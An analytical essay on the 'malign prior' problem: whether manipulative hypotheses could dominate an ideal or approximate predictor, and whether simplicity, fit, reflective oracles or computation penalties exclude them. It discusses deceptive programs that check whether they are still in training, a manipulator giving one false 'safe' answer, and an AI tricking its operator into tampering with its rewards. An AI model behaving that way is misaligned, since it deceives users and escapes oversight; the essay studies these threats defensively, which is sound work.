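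### Simulating a predictor that nobody can compute

nostalgebraist's objection concerns the predictor. The manipulators are supposed to simulate other civilisations and look for those that use the universal prior. But the universal prior is uncomputable, and the manipulators live inside a computer program. If another universe has the means to run the universal prior, they can't simulate that universe. If they can simulate it, then its inhabitants must be using something else, presumably a computable approximation, and it is not obvious that manipulators with weight in the universal prior have any weight in the approximation.

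Two considerations suggest that the manipulators would have very little influence over the predictor. First, people who want answers within their lifetimes will favour fast programs, and a program that runs a whole universe for billions of years before it prints anything is extremely slow. Second, to see what the predictor's users will ask, the manipulators have to simulate the users' universe, including the predictor, which is running the manipulators' own program among others. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time the simulated predictor reads the manipulators' output, they will have produced that output long ago and can no longer change it.

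One reader replied that manipulation rarely requires a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust, and can exploit this without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answered that approximations are sometimes wrong about what one wants to know. For example, a theory that leaves out the thin layer of air at a wing's surface gets the forces on the whole wing wrong. An approximate predictor inside a program would itself contain programs with cruder approximations, and nobody has worked out whether the errors stay small further down. The reader pointed out that chess programs can play well even if they treat moves far ahead as random. That makes approximate reasoning about a predictor plausible, though a chess program can learn from its results and the manipulators never find out whether they succeeded.

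A comment on Wyeth's post *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggests replacing the uncomputable ideal with a predictor that considers only programs of up to N bits and stops each one after T steps. The commenter finds this version easier to think about, and a computer could run it in principle. It also keeps the kind of log-loss guarantee that Bushnaq derived for capped programs. The difficulty nostalgebraist raised remains in this finite version, because the predictor runs about 2ᴺ programs for T steps each, while a program inside it gets only T steps. If N is 100, a program has roughly 10⁻³⁰ of the predictor's computing power.

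A clever shortcut could not close this gap completely, because no program in the class can follow the predictor's exact forecasts for long. Suppose a program of L bits could compute the forecasts within the time limit and always output the bit to which the predictor gave the lower probability. The predictor would lose at least one bit at every step, and the program would lose nothing. But the guarantee limits the difference between their losses to about L bits, so the program must run out of time or make an error after about L steps.

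A manipulator may not have to find or compute the predictor. In the sealed-room example, it has to output the past record and then "yes", so it needs to know what the users have observed and what they will do if they read "yes". It does not need the exact forecast, although a rough idea of it would help the manipulator judge whether the attempt was worthwhile. nostalgebraist's objection therefore shows that manipulation is harder, but does not rule it out.

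The sealed room is unusual, though, because no forecast is available inside it. Where people read forecasts and act on them, their behaviour depends on numbers that no program in the class can compute exactly. A manipulator then has to approximate those numbers to reproduce the record, but the honest hypothesis also has to approximate them to represent the people who read the forecasts.

### Letting hypotheses consult the predictor

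Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that learn about a world that includes themselves and other learners. A universe that contains an ideal Bayesian agent over the usual class of programs is not itself in that class, which they treat as a defect to repair. The guarantee for Bayesian prediction requires the true hypothesis to be in the class with positive weight, a condition known as a grain of truth. An ideal predictor whose forecasts affect the data may therefore lack this guarantee in its own world.

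A natural repair is to let every hypothesis look up the predictor's forecasts, but a program could then look up the forecast and do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering some questions at random. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to settle for itself. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether some program, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, and yes and no need not be equally likely.

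Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a "liar" machine. It queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the probability would be 0, and if it always answered no, the probability would be 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced these oracles in 2015, and earlier proofs show that at least one consistent set of answers always exists.

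When a program runs forever without producing a bit, a reflective oracle may divide the missing probability between 0 and 1 arbitrarily, which is a drawback for prediction. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also define an oracle that answers questions only about the predictor's own forecasts and leaves the missing probability out. They prove that such an oracle exists for every prior of the kind they consider, and that the resulting predictor's forecasts converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities in any universe in its class. The class includes all computable universes and also universes containing agents that use this predictor. Unlike reflective oracles, this oracle requires every agent to share one prior, and each program to fix a limit on its questions before it starts asking them for a given bit.

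Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, works with the older kind and proves that any hypothesis computable from the predictor's forecasts is already in the predictor's class. The predictor's total log-loss exceeds that of such a hypothesis by at most the length of the program that computes the hypothesis from the forecasts, plus a constant.

For example, suppose that depositors run on a bank with probability 0.1 + 0.6p, where p is the published forecast of a run. This hypothesis describes people who react to the predictor, and it takes only a few symbols to write down once the forecasts are available. If it is true, and the predictor keeps publishing forecasts for similar banks, p should approach 25%, the solution of p = 0.1 + 0.6p, where the forecast matches the depositors' behaviour.

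Kusum also shows what can go wrong without this property. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. They chose the odd bits using the forecasts of the ordinary universal predictor, so that its probability for the correct even bit never converges to 1. The reflective predictor does learn the rule. Its class contains a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on odd bits, so the predictor's total log loss can exceed that hypothesis's by only a finite amount. Their losses are equal on odd bits, so all of the excess comes from even bits, and the predictor's probability for the correct even bit must approach 1.

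Rescaling the ordinary predictor's probabilities so that they sum to 1 also fixes this failure, but Kusum's result covers looser rules as well. A rule might require only that a person returns a greeting between 80% and 95% of the time, and place no restriction on what else they do. If the rule and the constant together take 100 bits, the forecast will stray more than ten percentage points outside the permitted range at most about 3,500 times on average, however long the data run. So a predictor can learn a regularity in people's behaviour without a complete account of the people, even when some of them respond to its forecasts.

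### What the larger class lets in

A hypothesis class that contains people who react to forecasts also contains agents who use forecasts to manipulate. An ordinary class does not contain the predictor itself, so manipulators have to guess what the predictor currently expects. This makes the predictor harder to target, but it also means the predictor cannot exactly represent a world that it is part of. A reflective oracle removes this limitation by putting the predictor inside the class, but manipulators can then look up what the predictor expects and tell when a false prediction would have the most effect.

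Looking up the forecasts alone does not give a manipulator much weight. Suppose an agent passes on the predictor's forecasts until the decisive bit, then predicts "yes" with certainty. Its hypothesis gives the record before that bit the same probability as the predictor does, so its weight stays the same until then. If the hypothesis takes 60 bits to write down, its share at the decisive bit is 2⁻⁶⁰. To reach a half, it would have to make the record 2⁵⁹ times more probable than the predictor as a whole did. So a manipulator still needs a source of accuracy that the predictor lacks, such as the saving Christiano attributes to looking only at important forecasts.

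It is also unclear how much control such an agent would have over its message. In the discussion of nostalgebraist's objection, one reader suspected that anything sent through a reflective oracle would come out as noise. If the world acts against its forecast, the oracle has to randomize. If the world goes along with its forecast, several outcomes may be consistent, and nobody inside can choose among them. Another reader replied that if only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions are consistent, narrowing them down to those two still conveys 99 bits. Neither reader had a formal model, and the theorems of Meulemans and colleagues and of Kusum don't settle the question because they are about accuracy.

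Kusum modifies a predictor so that its forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in its class. The modified predictor stores each hypothesis's probabilities in its forecasts for certain histories, at most one of which can occur in any actual run of data, and it gives every sequence at least a third of the probability that the original predictor gave it. A rule against hypotheses computable from the forecasts would therefore exclude this predictor's entire class. A usable rule would instead have to exclude hypotheses that need the forecasts, as the depositors' hypothesis does.

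All of this concerns an ideal case, because nobody can build a reflective oracle. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but without indicating how close the approximation is. A real predictor will represent its own influence only roughly, and a manipulator inside it will have only a rough idea of the predictor.

### Doubts about motive and timing

Wyeth used to think this shouldn't be called an attack. He reasoned that if an ideal reasoner takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, we should too. He changed his mind when he saw that the universal prior might favour simulations for a bad reason, namely that it doesn't prefer worlds that contain a predictor. Reflective oracles partly fix this by allowing a hypothesis to contain the predictor, but Kusum's prior still depends only on description length, so it gives no extra weight to worlds that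 contain one.

Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice, because Adversaria, his imagined civilisation of simulators, would have to meet many conditions. Its universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time takes many bits. The civilisation needs a lot of computing power and has to care strongly about events in universes it can never visit, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. It may also have to coordinate with similar civilisations, which could be hard because a computable universe has no oracle for the universal prior, so its inhabitants may not be able to predict one another well.

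nostalgebraist has another reason to doubt the motive. If the predictor's users are themselves living in computable universes and trying to work out which one, they are in much the same position as the manipulators. A civilisation that decides to deceive such users is in effect deciding that others like it will deceive it, and all of them would do better to refrain. A reader replied that some powerful agents may be too naive to reason this way, so that others could exploit them without fearing the same treatment. The argument also has less force when the users are people with an ordinary computer program, since the manipulators have little to fear from them.

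Cohen and Hutter are more confident in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025). They reject six arguments that a very capable system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including Christiano's from 2016, which they call the "Cartesian Demon Argument". By their description, most of the six involve a subroutine that takes over the imitator's behaviour for its own ends, and a manipulative hypothesis would be such a subroutine. They conclude that extinction is unlikely, which is compatible with less drastic manipulation, such as one false answer about whether to switch on a machine.

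Wyeth's remaining argument is that Adversaria should lose weight over time. A hypothesis in which it interferes has to specify when, and few moments have short descriptions. There are fewer than 1,024 descriptions shorter than ten bits, and about a million shorter than twenty. If Adversaria interferes at moments that are easy to specify, those moments become rarer as history goes on, and a predictor that keeps passing them without interference should eventually assign a very low probability to being in such a simulation. Wyeth accepts that this could take many years. Wei Dai, whose reply he quotes, argues that the simulators could also abandon each simulation after interfering and start a new one that matches events so far, which would keep their combined weight from falling. Wyeth's argument works best against simulators that interfere often, and is weak against a manipulator that waits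 for one decisive bit, like the one in the sealed room.

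## The view that simplicity and fit already exclude manipulators

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero, and his colleagues are working on a predictor that would have no goals. They accept a very wide hypothesis class and expect the ordinary weighing of hypotheses to give manipulators hardly any weight. Their reasoning is that a hidden goal makes a hypothesis longer, which lowers its prior, and planning for the goal makes its predictions worse, which lowers its likelihood. If they are right, the class needs no special restriction, even if manipulators can find and compute the predictor.

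### The proposal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call the system Scientist AI. One part, the world model, generates causal theories, favouring those that are short and explain the data well. The other, a neural network called the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over those theories. People could ask it whether a drug is likely to work, or whether another AI system's proposed action would do harm. It would also forecast what deceptive agents do.

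Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that minimises ordinary log-loss has no such preference, but one that counts errors on a certain class double does. They argue that a randomly initialised network is very unlikely to have a coherent goal, because pursuing one takes many coordinated choices, and that the target of training, a disinterested description of the world, has no goal either. They see the difficulty in what happens between initialisation and that target. The target matters more for Christiano's argument, because his manipulators would already have weight in the exact posterior.

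An earlier paper, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), expressed more hope of training a model to pursue accurate prediction than to pursue other goals, because prediction is a simple goal. That argument is about the goal a trained model acquires, whereas Bengio and colleagues' argument is also about the hypotheses the predictor weighs.

### The double penalty

In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond to Christiano's 2016 post with two reasons why hypotheses with hidden agendas should do badly. First, the theories they consider consist of variables that each have a few direct causes, and adding an agent with goals takes extra bits. Ten extra bits divide a theory's prior weight by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and Bengio and colleagues expect elaborate agentic behaviour to need many more than ten.

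The second reason is that computing power is limited. The system uses the inference machine to estimate how well each theory fits the data. If a theory's implications take a lot of computation to work out, the estimate will be poor and tend to be too low. For example, the equations of quantum physics cover large molecules in principle, but nobody can solve them at that scale, so the system would come to rely on the rougher theories of chemistry. A long-term plan to take over would also use up computation without improving any prediction, so predictions would get worse somewhere else.

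The two penalties add up in bits. If the manipulative hypothesis is d bits longer than the honest one, and its total log-loss on the data is e bits higher, the posterior odds in favour of the honest hypothesis are

2^(d + e) to 1

If e is zero, only the difference in length matters, as in the sealed room. If planning worsens the fit by a thousandth of a bit per prediction, e reaches 1,000 after a million predictions, and a ten-bit difference in length hardly matters. The penalty for poor fit can therefore become much larger than the penalty for length, because it grows with the data. Bengio and colleagues offer the two penalties as reasons to think hidden agendas would be difficult to sustain, and call for more research on the threat.

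They also want every question to have exactly one correct answer. If a question assumes something impossible, the rules of probability allow any answer, so a hidden process could pick whichever suited it. Ruling out such questions removes this freedom, but a manipulative hypothesis still changes the average that defines the correct answer.

### A broad class and a neutral prior

In the 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues define the hypotheses more exactly, as causal models. A causal model is a program that takes any statement about the world and returns a rule for whether it is true, given other statements and some random noise. They require the class of hypotheses to contain at least one correct causal model. To make this plausible, they allow descriptions of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, which should cover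 every known scientific theory. The prior must give each causal model in the class a positive weight. They impose some structural rules, including that the predictor's outputs may not cause its training data, but they don't limit how much reasoning a causal model may contain.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that their predictor need not lose any of a language model's ability to predict text. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a text that begins "The minister will", the statement that "resign" comes next is true if the complete text begins "The minister will resign". The predictor's probabilities for such statements, one for each possible token, reproduce the language model's forecast. Bengio and colleagues present this as something an implementation should achieve and have not tested it. But if it holds, the class can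 still express whatever a language model captures about how people write, including their plans and deceptions.

A class this wide can include manipulators, for the reasons Christiano and Xu gave, so safety has to come from the weights given to hypotheses. The prior is meant to be neutral, for example by favouring short descriptions, and updating then reweights hypotheses only by how well they explain the data. Neither step depends on whether a forecast would lead to a good or bad outcome. Bengio and colleagues add that mechanisms able to sustain a difficult harmful plan should take up only a small part of the space of models, since most mechanisms lack the coordinated structure such a plan needs.

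Neutrality in this sense doesn't answer Christiano's argument, which is about the universal prior. That prior also has no preference among outcomes, and his manipulators gain weight because they have short descriptions. Their small share of the space doesn't help much either. In the sealed-room example, the honest hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the data then eliminate almost everything else. Whether the manipulators are excluded depends on how they compare with the honest hypotheses that are left.

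In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also prove that the exact posterior is neutral in a sense they call consequence-invariance. If two futures share the same past and have equal prior probability, such as heads and tails for a coin not yet tossed, swapping them throughout swaps the posterior's answers in the same way. They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a line, where any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes itself true. A predictor with a goal could choose its forecasts to push the marker towards a chosen point on the right from either side. A consequence-invariant predictor can't, because any pull towards that point must be matched by an equal pull towards its mirror image on the left. It could still steer the marker towards the centre, which is its own mirror image.

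The proof holds for any prior, including one that gives nearly all its weight to a manipulative hypothesis. If that hypothesis predicts that the person in the sealed room will answer "yes", "yes" and "no" are not equally probable, and consequence-invariance doesn't require the predictor to treat them alike. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariance provides neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even.

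### The bound on dangerous predictors

No computer can calculate the exact posterior, so people would use a neural network that approximates it. Training reduces a loss that measures how far the network's answers are from the exact posterior's, and only the exact posterior has a loss of zero. The main theorem of the 2026 paper is about what training might produce along the way. A safety check withholds any of the network's answers whose release would raise the estimated risk of harm too much. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with this check raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

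They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that those in one band have nearly the same loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's starting values are random. C is the largest factor by which training can raise the dangerous fraction within a band. At every step of training, then,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

After any amount of training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Nobody can compute either number directly, so the argument depends on reasons to think R is tiny and C is not huge.

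One reason for a tiny R is that serious harm may require many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In a talk, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, used the board game Go to make the same point. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes about 100 moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. (ELK is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.)

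These figures depend heavily on independence. The probability that random play would win all of a thousand games is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, but a program that searches for good moves needs no more code for a thousand games than for one. A single hidden planner could likewise coordinate all 10,000 errors. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues say their 1% figure is only for illustration.

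An appendix to the 2026 paper uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. In the simplest case, a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with many dimensions, and the predictor is dangerous only if enough of the error falls in a few particular dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, and at least half of the squared error required to fall in ten of them, the formula gives a fraction of dangerous predictors below 10⁻³⁵⁰. But Bengio and colleagues warn that this protection can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss, since many predictors with the same loss may then share those errors.

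The case for a moderate C is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing pushes training directly towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if they shared some feature that it selects for. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether such features predict danger among predictors with equal loss. Researchers could also search a band for dangerous predictors. This could disprove a small R, if they found many, but could not prove one.

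LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, explains that serious harm would take sustained dishonesty across many separate answers. In the sealed room, a single false answer is enough, so most of the sparsity argument does not apply there. The theorem would still apply if R were small for some other reason.

### What the bound assumes about the posterior

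The definition of danger uses the exact posterior's probabilities. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the exact posterior, used behind the safety check, would stay within the limit over the whole period of use. They note that checking each answer does not establish this, because many small increases in risk could add up. They leave out cases in which someone has engineered the prior or the data so that the posterior leads to harm.

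Manipulators in the exact posterior could undermine the guarantee in two ways. The posterior might exceed the limit by its own estimate. Predictors very close to it would then probably exceed the limit too, making R close to 1 and the bound useless. Alternatively, a manipulative hypothesis might dominate the posterior and give the harm a low probability. The posterior would then count as safe and the theorem would hold, but users would still be misled. The sparsity argument covers a network that gives a manipulative hypothesis more weight than the exact posterior does, but not one that correctly copies a large weight from the exact posterior.

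In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio limited the guarantee in a different way, saying that it concerns harm an AI system does because of goals nobody chose for it, not harm done by people who misuse it. He also plans to build agents from the predictor by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. An error in the posterior would then affect what the agent does as well as what its users believe.

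### When the posterior contains a malicious agent

Bengio and colleagues argue that the exact posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because it has no objective that depends on its own outputs. They add that such models should make the predictor more cautious, because a posterior that represents a malicious agent accurately will give a high probability to the harm that agent does, and the safety check will then withhold more answers. If a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior's explanation of the data, they expect people would discover it by asking the predictor for its explanations.

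This works well for an agent in the data. Suppose the person in the sealed room is a saboteur who wants the machine switched on because it will injure someone. An honest hypothesis represents the saboteur's plan and its effects, so it predicts that the saboteur will say "yes" and that switching on the machine would cause harm. The predictor needs no goals of its own to make either prediction.

The argument is weaker for an agent that targets the predictor. The civilisation in Adversaria chooses the hypothesis's answer to every question, including whether the machine is harmful. If it wants the machine turned on, it will say the machine is safe. The hypothesis contains a malicious agent, but that agent need not appear in the world that the answers describe.

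The safety check still gives some protection because it averages over all hypotheses. Suppose another AI system proposes to switch on the machine. Honest hypotheses assign harm a probability of 20% if the machine is on and 1% if it stays off, while the manipulative one assigns 1% in both cases. The check blocks the action if switching on the machine would raise the natural log-odds of harm by 1 or more.

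| Share of the manipulative hypothesis | Estimated probability of harm if the machine is on | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.2 | blocked |
| 50% | 10.5% | 2.5 | blocked |
| 90% | 2.9% | 1.1 | blocked |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 0.02 | allowed |

In this example, the manipulators need a little over 90% of the weight, a lead of just over three bits. The safety check therefore protects against a manipulator slightly ahead of the honest hypotheses, but not against one ten bits ahead.

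### Ten bits longer than what?

The ten-bit penalty is based on treating the manipulative hypothesis as an honest theory with something added. Christiano's manipulators come from a different program, which starts with another universe. By the earlier count, considering only important forecasts could save such a program more bits than it needs for its universe, output channel and motivated inhabitants. Bengio and colleagues count the bits needed to add an agent but no comparable saving. If the saving exceeds the bits needed by ten, the factor of 1,024 favours the manipulators instead.

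Their best answer is in the 2026 paper's account of how statements get their meaning. A variable such as "this machine is safe" has to help explain many kinds of evidence, including measurements, paraphrases, translations, and what different people have said about the machine. A hypothesis that gave the variable another meaning, such as "safe, or useful to Adversaria", would need extra bits to describe the exception. Those bits would lower the hypothesis's weight unless the exception improved its fit to the data enough to make up for them. An exception that took 15 bits and explained nothing would leave the hypothesis with 1/32,768 of the weight it would have without the exception.

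This is a good answer to a hypothesis that is honest apart from an exception. It is less clear that this answer works against another universe, whose inhabitants could simulate ours and give consistent answers about all of this evidence. The causal format still makes their task somewhat harder. A program that predicts camera data only has to output a string of bits, but a causal model has to respond to any statement it receives. The model would have to pass each statement to the inhabitants or look up their answer in a list, and either would make the program longer, though nobody has estimated by how much.

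For simplicity and fit to exclude a manipulative theory, the system must also consider an honest rival. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that a search for good theories can never be sure of having found them all. A system that found a manipulative theory but missed the honest one would give the manipulative theory too much weight, however long its description. They suggest giving the system access to every scientific theory people have already proposed, so that it could not miss any of those. This makes the system more likely to compare the manipulative theory with an honest one, but doesn't determine which is shorter.

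### A manipulator that copies the data

The manipulator in the sealed room avoids the penalty for poor fit, because it matches the honest hypothesis until the decisive bit.

Bengio and colleagues can reply that copying the data while also planning takes more computation than copying alone. When computation is limited, planning would therefore reduce accuracy, and even a tiny loss of accuracy becomes decisive over a long run of data. This is probably their strongest argument against manipulators, but it applies only to the approximate system. In the exact posterior, a hypothesis's likelihood depends on the probabilities it assigns, not on the computation needed to produce them. More computing power brings their system closer to the exact posterior, which they regard as an advantage. But it also weakens the penalty for planning, so the system could become less protected against manipulators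 as it becomes more accurate.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also require every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already applies to some past event, just as the same laws of physics hold at all times. This would exclude a hypothesis that follows one mechanism until 2030 and an unrelated one afterwards. But a manipulator may follow the same mechanism throughout. At every step, an agent works out whether giving a false answer would be worthwhile, and during the training period it always concludes that it would not. The same mechanism then produces both the earlier bits and the decisive one, and it fits the data perfectly.

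### Machinery that a theory of people already contains

Bengio and colleagues expect agentic behaviour to take many more than ten bits to specify because a planner is complicated. But a hypothesis that predicts people well already contains something that can plan. Suppose that writing a planner from scratch takes 5,000 bits, while reusing the one already in the hypothesis takes a 20-bit instruction. A manipulative version of that hypothesis would need only those 20 extra bits, plus enough to specify the manipulator's aim and when it interferes.

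Defenders of this view would reply that representing a planner is different from letting it choose the forecast. The honest hypothesis uses its planner to predict what people do, but has no instruction to aim the planner at the predictor's users. Adding that instruction makes a hypothesis longer, even if the planner itself adds no length. If no complete description of an aim and its occasions is a prefix of another, Kraft's inequality limits the combined weight of all the manipulative versions to 2⁻²⁰ of the honest hypothesis's weight, or about one in a million, however many aims and occasions are possible. The argument from simplicity therefore holds up fairly well for hypotheses made by adding a manipulator to an honest theory.

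How well this works depends on the length of the shared instruction. If it takes only three bits, the manipulative versions could together have an eighth of the honest hypothesis's weight. The instruction might be especially short in a hypothesis about the author who writes for AI readers, because that hypothesis already represents someone who knows about the predictor and wants to influence it. A manipulative version would only need to let the author choose the forecast as well as the text.

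## The view that limits on computation can separate the two kinds

A hypothesis that simulates a person and also works out how to influence the predictor's users may be only a few bits longer than one that just simulates the person, if it reuses the same planner. But it has to run the planner a second time, which takes more computation. A tight limit on computation might therefore exclude the manipulative hypothesis and keep the other, even where a limit on length could not. Christiano blamed the trouble with the universal prior on "too much compute". In *Open question* (2018), he suspected that the fastest way to solve any particular problem would not involve manipulators.

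The cap on computation has to be high enough to admit the honest hypothesis, which in the sealed room has to simulate a year of a skilled person's thought. Suppose this takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²² operations for the year. If a manipulator also had to simulate the year, and needed the equivalent of one day of human thought for its plan, it would use about 0.3% more computation than the honest hypothesis. The designers could exclude it with a cap only if they knew how much computation the honest hypothesis needs to within about 0.3%.

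The manipulator doesn't have to simulate the person's year of thought. It has to reproduce the past record, but it isn't trying to predict the decisive bit correctly, so it can output "yes" without working out what the person would have concluded. Any cap that allows enough computation for a year of honest thought therefore gives the manipulator up to a year to plan. A cap works better where the predictor has little thinking to reproduce. A hypothesis about which key someone presses out of habit might need a few thousand operations, too few for much planning.

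### Penalties on running time

Instead of a cap, the designers could lower a hypothesis's weight according to how long it runs. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, trace this idea from Leonid Levin to a prior that Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced and Filan and colleagues improved. In Levin's measure, a program of L bits that runs for t steps has a cost of

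L + log₂ t

bits, so doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit to the program.

This penalty is mild. If it takes 10¹²⁰ steps to run our universe up to the moment when the person types, the penalty for an honest hypothesis that starts from the laws of physics is about 400 bits. A hypothesis that started with the person and the room would avoid most of that, but it would have to describe a human brain directly, which surely takes far more than 400 bits. So the honest hypothesis probably still runs a whole universe, and its advantage under the penalty depends on how much longer the manipulators' program runs. Running a thousand times as long adds 10 bits, and running 10³⁰ times as long adds 100. A large factor is plausible because Christiano's manipulators live in one universe and have to learn about ours from inside it, and 100 bits would cancel many of the leads estimated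 for them.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a running-time penalty as a defence against the zoos, the planets where aliens interfere with what the person says. Taylor doubts that manipulative hypotheses would have to incur this penalty, because they need not simulate the aliens' universe. A hypothesis could instead reason abstractly about how likely Earth is to be in a zoo, using something like a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Such a hypothesis could be both short and fast.

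A commenter asked how the reasoner would know what to predict, since it would apparently have to simulate the aliens to find out which bits they choose. The commenter also couldn't see why an Earth under alien control would get more weight than one that wasn't, unless there were a great many zoos, each about as probable as the real Earth, that together outweighed the real Earth.

The reply is convincing for long messages. A thousand-word manipulative letter depends on many of the aliens' choices, and a reasoner that guessed at them would probably produce something useless. But in the sealed room the reasoner only has to guess whether the aliens would want the machine on, which is one bit. People often guess what strangers want without simulating their brains, and a rough guess might be good enough here.

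A harsher penalty would add a fixed number of bits per operation. Suppose the designers set the rate so that a day of human thought adds 20 bits. A manipulator that plans for a day would then get about a millionth of the weight of an otherwise equal hypothesis. But the honest hypothesis would be penalised 7,300 bits for simulating the year. It would lose to a hypothesis that simulates the person up to the present, skips the year and gives "yes" and "no" 50% each. That hypothesis fits the past record just as well, so it would dominate, and the users would get a safe but uninformative forecast. The manipulator also skips the year, so it would be about 7,280 bits ahead of the honest hypothesis. Even Levin's mild penalty can favour the manipulator here, by up to log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, if both start from the same model of the person.

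*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* is more hopeful about penalising length and running time together. The post compares three kinds of learned program that search for good actions:

- An honest program stores a description of its task and gets on with it.
- A short, slow deceiver stores only a simple aim of its own. On every occasion it works out again that doing the task well will help it later.
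- A fast deceiver stores the task as well as its own aim, and checks whether it is still in training, for example by looking for the factors of a very large number that nobody has yet factored.

The honest program is longer than the deceiver but runs faster. The post's author expects that storing a fact generally takes fewer resources than deriving it again by search, so a suitable exchange rate between bits and steps would favour the honest program. The author calls this an intuition and invites others to test it.

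The fast deceiver is closer to the manipulator in the sealed room, and the author thinks it loses only narrowly by each measure. A restriction needs a margin of about 20 bits. The author warns that a speed penalty stops working properly once a program can retain information between tasks, because the program can then plan once and keep the conclusion. A hypothesis that follows one person's record has this kind of memory throughout.

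Penalizing computation may reduce accuracy even on ordinary data. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher quoted in the post, points to double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the network grows. The peak comes when the network is just large enough to fit its training data. If smaller networks count as faster, choosing the fastest one that fits the data means choosing one near the peak. The post's author thinks a moderate penalty would avoid most of this loss.

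### A penalty on memory

Memory may be a better resource to limit than time, because a person who thinks for a year needs little more memory than a person who thinks for a day. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a memory penalty to keep a learning system from seeking power. The system earns rewards from a human operator who sits with it in a locked room, and an episode ends when the door opens. The system maximizes only the rewards in the current episode, so it has no incentive to influence the outside world as long as it predicts that doing so would not increase those rewards.

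Limits on computation might not separate the two kinds. The system chooses its actions using the most probable of its world-models, which are its hypotheses about how observations and rewards depend on its actions. In one such model, the reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is whatever the computer's memory ends up containing, so the system could get more reward by tricking the operator into arranging for the memory to be tampered with after they leave. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the past equally well.

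To favour the harmless model, Cohen and colleagues represent each world-model as a Turing machine that has only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. They multiply its prior weight by β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1, so the penalty per cell is one bit at β = 1/2 and ten bits at β = 1/1,024. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode, whereas a model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can update it afterwards without penalty.

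Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate model in which the system's actions affect its rewards through the outside world uses more cells than the true model. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that the system eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The proof combines all the models that need more memory than the true one into a single mixture. The chance that the mixture's likelihood keeps returning to at least c times that of the true model is at most 1/c. A small enough β gives the true model a prior lead by a factor of more than c, so the chance that the system keeps preferring one of these models is also at most 1/c, or 0.1% when c = 1,000. In the long run, the system's preferred model also becomes accurate, and the proof assumes that an accurate model is harmless if it uses no more memory than the true one.

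As evidence for the assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, and found that the programs used more memory in larger environments. They present this as a proof of concept. The result supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but doing well on simulated tasks is very different from modeling the outside world.

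The theorem is about a system that seeks rewards, but the same penalty could apply to hypotheses about a person. Suppose that simulating the person and the room takes 10¹⁵ cells, and that a manipulator needs another 1% to plan while keeping track of the person. At one bit per cell, those extra cells add 10¹³ bits to the manipulator's penalty, far more than any saving in Christiano's argument. No other limit on computation gives a better result.

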